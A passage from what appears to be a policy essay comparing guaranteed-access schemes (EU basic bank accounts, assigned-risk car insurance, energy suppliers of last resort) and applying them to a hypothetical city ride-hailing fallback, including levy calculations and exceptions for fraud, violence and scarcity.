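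The directive doesn't list a poor credit score as a ground for refusal. The bank has little to lose if a customer is short of money, because it doesn't have to offer an overdraft. It must refuse an applicant if opening the account would break money-laundering rules. Countries may also let banks refuse people who already have an account, and may add limited grounds to prevent abuse. A bank can close an account immediately if the customer deliberately used it for illegal purposes, but must give two months' notice if the customer has stopped using it.

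Banks opened nearly 2 million basic accounts in 2023 and refused 24,545 applications, or 1.2%, according to the European Commission's *Rapport de la Commission rassemblant les données relatives aux comptes de paiement* (2025). That rate is probably too low, because Romania counted accounts of every type and many Greeks use standard accounts as basic ones. Those two countries supplied 55% of the new accounts, and leaving them out raises the refusal rate to about 2.5%. Spanish banks refused 16.7% of applications and French banks 15.1%. One common reason was the applicant's bad history with the bank. The directive does not include this as a general ground for refusal, though some national laws may allow it.

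The money-laundering exception is the guarantee's biggest weakness for someone a model has flagged. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2023)249* (2023) describes banks turning away whole categories of customers because they seem risky. Applicants often don't find out why, because the law forbids banks to tip off people they suspect. So a person who can't be refused an account because of a credit score may still lose it because of a suspicion they have no way to answer.

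Finance Watch (2024), a campaign group, thinks the persistently high number of people without accounts suggests the directive may be falling short. The Commission considers the directive's aim broadly achieved, since about 95% of people have an account. But the guarantee exists mainly for the other 5%. Some of them have too little money to want an account or don't trust banks, so the 5% figure doesn't show how many tried to get one and failed.

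### Car insurance for drivers nobody wants

Most American drivers need insurance to drive legally, so those whom every insurer refuses can't legally drive. Massachusetts once made insurers accept everyone who applied, much as a common carrier must. It repealed that rule in 1983 and set up a separate system for the drivers insurers didn't want. Every state now has a system for these drivers, usually an assigned-risk plan that distributes them among insurers.

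Commonwealth Automobile Reinsurers' *Rules of Operation* (2024) limits the Massachusetts plan to drivers who have tried and failed to buy insurance in the previous 15 days. The plan assigns each driver to an insurer at random, with larger companies getting more drivers. A driver who has sued the assigned insurer or formally complained about it can ask for another, but can't choose which. Drivers can buy up to $250,000 of cover for each person they injure, and they pay the lower of the plan's rate and the insurer's own.

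The insurer can refuse if someone who usually drives the car has no licence or owes premiums from the past 12 months. People whose policies an insurer cancelled for non-payment can return once they have paid what they owe, but for two years they may have to pay 80% of the premium upfront instead of the usual 25% or 30%.

Someone convicted of vehicular homicide or insurance fraud in the past five years can still get liability insurance if they have a licence. But the insurer must either charge extra to cover the driver's own car against damage and theft, or refuse to cover it. Liability insurance pays the people a bad driver injures, so refusing it could leave them without compensation.

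Few drivers need these plans. In Massachusetts, the plan's share of the private car market rose from 0.4% in 2022 to 1.9% in 2024 (Traynham, *Operational Reports*, 2026). The national share fell from 5.6% of premiums in 1992 to 1.5% in 2000 (Claims Journal, 2004).

Drivers who do need assigned-risk plans are expensive to insure. Insurance Journal (2002) reports that for every $100 of premiums in 2000, these plans had about $188 of losses, compared with about $85 for private insurers. Rowland and Kwolek (2017), in *Caution! Assigned Risk*, put the fixed administrative costs at over $1,000 a policy, partly because insurers must be ready for customers who rarely come. In 2016, 33 states each had fewer than 100 new policies in their plans.

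### When an energy company fails

In Britain, a "supplier of last resort" is the company that takes over a bankrupt energy supplier's customers. The energy regulator, Ofgem, chooses it, and the customers keep their electricity and gas without having to apply. Nearly 30 suppliers failed in 2021 and 2022, when wholesale prices soared, and about 2.4 million customers moved this way. The National Audit Office put the cost at £2.7 billion, or over £1,100 for each customer moved. Every household helped pay for this through its energy bills, at about £94 each.

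Germany also has a guarantee for people whom other suppliers won't take. The company that supplies the most households in an area must generally supply any household there at a published tariff, which is often higher than its competitors' prices. It can still disconnect people who don't pay, and German suppliers cut off more than 200,000 electricity customers in 2023.

British suppliers more often move customers who are in debt to prepayment meters than disconnect them. The supplier then never has to cut them off, but their power goes off when the credit runs out. Official disconnection figures can therefore be very low even when people are losing power.

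| Scheme | Must the person have been refused? | Main reasons to refuse or cut off | Who bears the extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU basic account | No | Money-laundering rules, illegal use, another account | Banks, and presumably their other customers |
| Massachusetts car insurance | Yes | No licence, unpaid premiums | Insurers, and presumably their other customers |
| German basic electricity supply | No | Non-payment | Largely customers on the basic tariff |
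| British supplier of last resort | No, but their supplier must have failed | None at the time of the move | All households |

The insurance plan and both energy schemes are close to unconditional in the sense that matters most for exit rights. The driver's risk score affects the price but can't exclude the driver. The remaining exclusions mostly depend on checkable facts, such as whether the driver has a licence or has paid the bill. The bank account has the same protection against exclusion based on credit scores, but much less against exclusion based on suspicion of crime.

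### One provider or a rota?

If Calder wanted a similar scheme for rides, it could choose one company to carry everyone the others refuse, or rotate these riders among all three. Rotation divides the burden fairly, but each company then needs staff who know how to handle a few unusual customers. In Rowland and Kwolek's example, an insurer that receives $100,000 in premiums from assigned drivers loses $65,000 if it handles them itself and $50,000 if it pays a specialist to take them.

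Specialists can disappear too. In the states where insurers negotiate these deals themselves, the number of specialists had fallen from a peak of 11 to two by 2017. A city that relied on one small taxi firm would have the same problem if the firm closed.

A third option lets the company keep the customer but pass the cost to a shared fund, as in North Carolina's scheme for car insurance. Insurance Journal (2008) reports that the scheme covered a quarter of the state's cars that year, and that nearly 70% of those belonged to drivers with clean records. Each insurer had its own method of choosing which drivers' costs to pass on. Calder's dispatcher could charge the fund for any rider it expected to lose money on, even one who had done nothing wrong. The city could discourage this by making the dispatcher pay part of every cost it passed on, and the full cost for riders it had removed by mistake.

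Requiring people to be refused before they qualify limits how many do, but it also takes time. Better Regulation's *Article 25 Mechanism in the event of refusal of a payment account* (2014) describes a compromise in the EU directive. Countries may set up a free basic account for people whom banks have denied a paid one, and everyone keeps the ordinary right to apply. Gwen can't spend a week collecting refusals from three companies, so the dispatcher's removal notice could enrol her in the fallback automatically, much as British energy customers move without filling in a form.

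The size of the minimum matters just as much. Four free rides a month would be generous for most residents of Calder, but Gwen needs about 26 to get to and from dialysis. A basic bank account works well because people need roughly the same few services from it and the bank can allow unlimited transactions at little cost. Each ride costs money, so the city would have to give more rides to people with a medical need, and somebody would have to check that need.

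### What the guarantee costs everyone else

Suppose 2% of a service's users need a fallback that costs $600 a year more than ordinary service. For every 100 users, the extra cost is $1,200, and spreading it over the other 98 adds about $12.24 a year to each one's bill. In general, if *s* is the share who need the fallback and *c* is the extra cost for each of them, the levy is

*s* × *c* ÷ (1 − *s*)

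The levy rises quickly if the guarantee attracts more people or people who cost more to serve. It rises further if some payers leave. The last column below assumes that each extra dollar of levy drives away 0.5% of them.

| Share on the fallback | Extra cost each | Levy if nobody leaves | Levy if some payers leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $600 | $12.24 | $13.10 |
| 4% | $600 | $25.00 | $29.29 |
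| 4% | $900 | $37.50 | $50.00 |
| 6% | $900 | $57.45 | No levy is enough |

In the third row, a quarter of the payers leave, so the remaining 72 each pay $50. In the fourth, no increase covers the cost because too many payers leave. Under this assumption, a levy raises the most at $100, when half the payers have left and the revenue equals $50 per original payer.

The first row is the most realistic for Calder if the fallback is for people companies have refused, since few drivers end up in assigned-risk plans. But a minimum open to anyone could attract far more people, especially if it was cheaper than an ordinary ride. Charging fallback users the normal fare and having the levy cover only the extra cost would remove most of that appeal.

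It also matters who pays the levy. If only the dispatcher's riders pay, they can avoid it by switching to a taxi firm. A levy on every ride in the city is harder to avoid, though people could still drive or take the bus. Nobody can avoid general taxation by changing how they travel, and a progressive tax charges richer people more. But a council short of money can cut a tax-funded service, and the people who rely on it have few votes. For a small scheme, a levy on all rides seems the better choice. If the cost approaches the bottom rows of the table, public money is probably the only way to keep the scheme going.

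### Does the guarantee survive bad behaviour?

Non-payment is the easiest case, because a company can charge in advance. If Gwen paid for each ride before it started, the dispatcher couldn't lose anything by taking her, and the dispute over her old fares could continue separately. But prepayment doesn't help people who have no money. If a ride to hospital is a critical resource, somebody has to subsidise it for them, and the British meters show how easily a government can overlook this.

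Rules on fraud should distinguish between what someone has done and what a model has flagged. Under the Massachusetts plan, insurance fraud restricts a person's cover only after a conviction, although an insurer can also act on an intentional false claim. Banks often act on much less evidence. A fallback should keep running during a fraud investigation, with the particular risk removed, for instance by fixing each fare in advance. A rider who can't dispute a fare afterwards can't make a false refund claim, but she also loses her protection if the driver overcharges her.

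None of these schemes would replace Farid's lost income. Temporary income support would suit him better, and the dispatcher would repay the money if it had removed him wrongly.

Violence is a harder case because a driver has to sit in the car with the passenger. The driver's safety rules out giving Colin a right to the dispatcher's ordinary service, and probably to any taxi with a lone driver. But guaranteeing someone a resource doesn't require guaranteeing them service from a particular provider. Colin can lose his place with the dispatcher and both taxi firms and still reach the hospital if the city has arranged another way to get there, perhaps a patient transport van with a trained attendant and a screen between him and the driver.

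Such a service would cost the city little overall, despite the high cost per person served. Suppose Calder has 100,000 riders, 20 of whom are too dangerous for ordinary taxis. If each of the 20 takes ten special rides a year at $150 more than a normal fare, the total is $30,000 a year, or 30 cents per rider. The attendant must still be free to refuse a ride if Colin turns up with a knife. The city would then owe him another attempt once he was no longer an immediate danger, or an ambulance if he couldn't wait.

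A guarantee from "some source" fails if each company can assume that another will provide it. The assigned-risk plan prevents this by naming a particular insurer, and Germany likewise names a particular electricity supplier. In most EU countries every bank has to offer the basic account, so an applicant refused by one bank can try another. That works less well if all the banks rely on the same money-laundering database. Calder would need to name a company, or one of its own departments, that has to provide the ride when everyone else has refused.

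### When there isn't enough to go round

A bank can open another account and an insurer can write another policy whenever they like, but rides, homes and computing power can run out. When they do, a guarantee determines who goes first. If 1,000 people in Calder want a ride at the same time and there are only 900 cars, each person has a 10% chance of missing out. If 20 people on the fallback go first, the chance for the other 980 rises to 10.2%, which they would hardly notice. If 500 go first, the chance for the other 500 doubles to 20%.

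Giving a small group priority is therefore workable even during a shortage, but giving half the city priority mostly moves the shortage onto the other half. On New Year's Eve, Calder could give priority to people with medical needs and leave everyone else on the fallback to wait like any other rider. Assigned-risk plans otherwise carry over to rides fairly well, since companies could divide the riders by market share. The British energy scheme would be useful if a driverless taxi company went bankrupt, because another company could take over its customers if the new company had enough cars or could run the failed company's.

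Housing is the worst fit for these schemes. Assigning refused tenants to landlords would help only when a landlord had an empty flat, and the tenant might have to move across the city. Scotland has given nearly all unintentionally homeless households a right to settled housing since the end of 2012, but about 16,000 households were in temporary accommodation in March 2024. The right gave them a claim on the next suitable home, but they can wait a long time for one.

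Insuring the landlord is more promising for someone like Mary Louis. Her voucher covered about 69% of the rent, so at a hypothetical rent of $1,500 a month she would have owed $465 herself. A public fund that promised to cover up to three months of her missed payments would risk $1,395. If one tenant in ten missed all three payments and the rest missed none, the fund would pay an average of about $140 per tenant. The landlord would then have little financial reason to care about her score. Refused tenants would have a fairer chance at existing homes, though if she got a flat, somebody else would miss out on it.

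People who lose an account with a computing provider lose several services, and a guarantee could treat each differently. Storage and email are plentiful, so a basic account like the EU's could let a banned user keep their messages, download their files and sign in to other services. It would cost the company little and would have spared Noah much of the damage. Access to the best AI models is scarcer, and it would be reckless to guarantee it to someone who had used one to break into a hospital's computers. A legitimate developer could instead get a modest monthly allowance from another company or a public computing centre, with the more dangerous capabilities switched off. When chips were short, the developer might have to wait a long time to use the allowance, and a start-up with customers waiting could still go out of business.
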